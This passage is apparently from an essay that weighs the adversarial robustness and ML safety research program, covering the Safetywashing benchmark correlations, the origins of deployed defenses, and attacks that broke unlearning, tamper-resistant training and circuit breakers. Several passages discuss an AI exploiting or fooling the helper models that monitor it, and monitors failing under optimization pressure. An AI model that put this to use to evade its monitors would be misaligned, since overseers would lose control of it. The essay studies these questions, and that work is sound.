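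Greenblatt and Shlegeris hold a moderate version of this view. They think most potential researchers would do more good by working to prevent an AI takeover than by doing most research on misuse through a company's service. They still want companies to deal with misuse. They see some overlap in methods, because limiting what an untrustworthy AI can do also involves monitors, audits and a limited budget for human review, but they expect the solutions to the two problems to be mostly separate.

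*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) quotes a much more extreme version, in which nobody knows how to control an artificial general intelligence, so everyone dies no matter who builds it, and bad actors could do no worse than good ones. That argument is sound only if loss of control is practically certain. Anyone who sees a decent chance that AI can be controlled, or that weaker systems will cause a disaster before general intelligence arrives, has reason to care about misuse too.

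The program's proponents reply that misaligned AI is itself a robustness problem. The 2021 paper argued that an AI trained against a learned scorer will tend to find the scorer's mistakes. Hendrycks and Mazeika added that making attacks harder is a long-term strategy, since it applies to hypothetical strong AI optimizers as well as to people.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from FAR.AI, makes this more precise by separating the main system from its "helpers", the models that train or supervise it. It rates a range of popular alignment proposals by whether the main system could exploit its helper and would have a reason to. The ratings are subjective, but many proposals are rated high risk and all carry some risk. FAR.AI is less worried about attackers fooling an aligned main system, particularly if the system can improve itself and repair the fault.

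Circuit breakers and refusal training protect the main system, a problem FAR.AI considers less important. But monitors are helper systems, so making them hard to fool is closer to what alignment researchers need. The probe Anthropic uses to monitor a chatbot's activations is similar in form to one that could monitor an AI for deception.

A person trying to get past a classifier sends a limited number of messages and has to make sense in the end, whereas a training process can optimize against a scorer for millions of steps without its output having to look normal. A monitor that withstands human attackers might therefore fail quickly when a model is trained against it. Developers can avoid part of the problem by training without a scorer, as DPO does with people's preferences, but the problem returns wherever they use one AI to grade or supervise another.

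Removing dangerous knowledge is a partial exception to the objection, because a model that has never learned virology can't use it for its own purposes either. The protection would be limited if the model could read papers, since Deep Ignorance models did well when given the missing information. On the whole, research on misuse has helped with misaligned AI only indirectly, through better monitors and better tests of those monitors.

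### Whether more capable models become robust on their own

Robustness research would have been largely unnecessary if larger and better models resisted attack without special effort. One common argument against the field, which Ren and colleagues list, is that a superintelligent system surely wouldn't fall for an adversarial example. They thought nobody could settle such questions by argument, so they measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks correlate with general ability.

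*Safetywashing* is named for the practice it warns against, in which a company presents ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika had made a related recommendation in 2022, that safety researchers report a method's effect on general ability as well as on safety. *Safetywashing* turns this into a three-step test for whole benchmarks.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability in a table $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

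Second, they looked for the one weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most, known as the first principal component, $PC_1$. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation. The capabilities score of model $i$ is

$$\text{score}_i=(B\cdot PC_1)_i$$

Third, they turned every safety benchmark around where necessary so that a higher number means a safer model, and computed the Spearman correlation between safety and the capabilities score. This correlation compares rankings. For $n$ models with no ties it is

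$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Take five models ranked 1 to 5 in ability, whose safety ranks are 4, 5, 3, 1 and 2. The differences are 3, 3, 0, 3 and 3 in size, their squares add up to 36, and $\rho=1-216/120=-0.8$. The more capable models in this example are mostly the less safe ones.

Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the mathematics scores of two American college entrance tests correlate at 81.5%. The table gives their results for robustness and for WMDP. For the image tests, they measured ability by ordinary classification accuracy.

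| Benchmark | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Language questions chosen because they fooled older models (ANLI) | 81.5% |
| Altered versions of ordinary language tests (AdvGLUE) | 65.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Jailbreaks written by another language model | −42.8% |
| The automated text search of 2023 | −28.4% |
| Natural photographs that are hard to classify (ImageNet-A) | 97.9% |
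| Images altered by the search method of Mądry and colleagues | −41.8% |
| WMDP biology | −87.5% |
| WMDP chemistry | −81.1% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | −86.0% |

More capable models did better on fixed collections of difficult examples, but they were no better at resisting jailbreaks or attacks that search for altered images to fool them. The close match between the text and image results suggests that the older research on images was studying a real problem that general progress doesn't remove. Xander Davies's account of why some safeguards have improved supports the same conclusion.

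Ren and colleagues reversed the WMDP scores, so a correlation of −87.5% means that more capable models know much more of the hazardous biology, which agrees with the pattern in Li and colleagues' four models. Ren and colleagues take the negative sign to mean that nobody can use WMDP for safetywashing. That is right in the sense that a company can't raise its WMDP safety score by building a more capable model, but it could raise the score by building a less capable one.

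The paper isn't a neutral assessment of the field. Most of its researchers, including Hendrycks, worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had helped create WMDP, the circuit-breaker method and the 2023 attack. The subjects they worked on came out well, while alignment with human preferences and the supervision of superhuman AI, which others had promoted, came out badly. The correlations also come from 26 chat models available by mid-2024 and partly reflect how much refusal training each company chose to do. A different set of models might give somewhat different numbers for jailbreaks, where the correlations are modest. The paper itself warns that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good.

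Even so, the result removes one easy reason to dismiss the program, because as of 2024 a company couldn't make its models resist attack just by scaling them up.

### Where the deployed defenses came from

The agenda papers outlined several of the later defenses, but this does not show that the papers produced them. For each defense, the table lists what the papers proposed, the research it mainly grew from, and the use that developers have documented in their leading models.

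| Defense | Proposal in the 2021 agenda | Main source of the method | Documented use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Teach models to forget a hazardous capability | Deletion of personal data, editing of representations | None |
| Circuit breakers | Models with robust representations | RMU and other work on representations | None beyond a small model from Gray Swan |
| Tamper-resistant training | None | Adversarial training, meta-learning | None |
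| Filtered pretraining data | Training techniques that keep a model from acquiring a capability | Selection of training text | Several developers, with few details |
| Classifiers and probes | Detectors that flag malicious use | Content moderation, red teaming | Anthropic and OpenAI |

The methods closest to robustness and unlearning research have the weakest record of use, and the defenses that companies describe come mainly from elsewhere. In the agenda, Hendrycks and colleagues warned that people might fine-tune advanced models for hacking, but they proposed no defense against this kind of tampering.

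Companies use robustness research indirectly when they train and test their classifiers, and much of what they learn from it is how defenses fail. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of the 2021 agenda, presented his field to alignment researchers as "a cautionary tale". He told them that it is relatively easy to make a model look aligned and warned what the next ten years might be like if they followed the same path.

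Carlini has also done much of the testing. He co-wrote the 2023 attack paper, the study that broke TAR and the 2025 study that defeated circuit breakers. This work is a real contribution from the older field to the newer one, but he would very likely have done it without a research agenda about catastrophe, because he had been breaking published defenses for years before 2021.

The claim that earlier research produced what developers later used is therefore true of the testing but only partly true of the defenses. The claim is stronger for the ML safety program as a whole than for adversarial robustness alone, because the program also included monitoring.

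### Whether progress came sooner

The agenda papers gave several reasons to start early. Hendrycks and colleagues cited a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. They compared AI with the internet, which its designers built with little thought for security and which engineers have been patching ever since. They also argued that safety methods need time as well as expert review, because errors can go unnoticed for years, as one did in Alfred Kempe's nineteenth-century proof of the four color theorem.

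Hendrycks and Mazeika also argued that researchers should have tools ready for when somebody in charge suddenly wants them, quoting Milton Friedman's remark that the actions people take in a crisis "depend on the ideas that are lying around".

Anthropic's experience in 2025 is the closest thing to a test of that argument. The program's own researchers had already developed unlearning, circuit breakers and tamper-resistant training, but the company chose classifiers because those tools weren't good enough or convenient enough.

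The older methods would also have existed without the program. Adversarial training was years older than the first agenda paper, and unlearning grew out of privacy law. Hendrycks and Mazeika rated adversarial robustness as the least neglected area on their list, so it is hard to credit the program with creating that field.

The program may have changed what people worked on next. The Center for AI Safety's role in the 2023 attack, WMDP, RMU and circuit breakers is hard to put down to coincidence. A benchmark like WMDP was expensive, legally awkward and unlikely to make anyone money, so without an organization devoted to catastrophic risk it might have appeared later or not at all. Later researchers used WMDP to test both unlearning and filtered pretraining data. An effect on timing is plausible, though nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

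Some evidence supports the argument about testing over time. Łucki and colleagues recovered the knowledge that RMU had hidden about seven months after its release. TAR lasted about four months, and outsiders broke circuit breakers within weeks. These testers had inherited adaptive attacks from research on images, but the practice of testing defenses this way had not spread far. Nasr and colleagues were still breaking published defenses in October 2025.

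Of the four claims, the one about timing has the least support. The program probably led researchers to measure hazardous knowledge sooner, and to find out sooner that early safeguards didn't work. There is no good evidence that the safeguards companies now rely on arrived sooner because of it.
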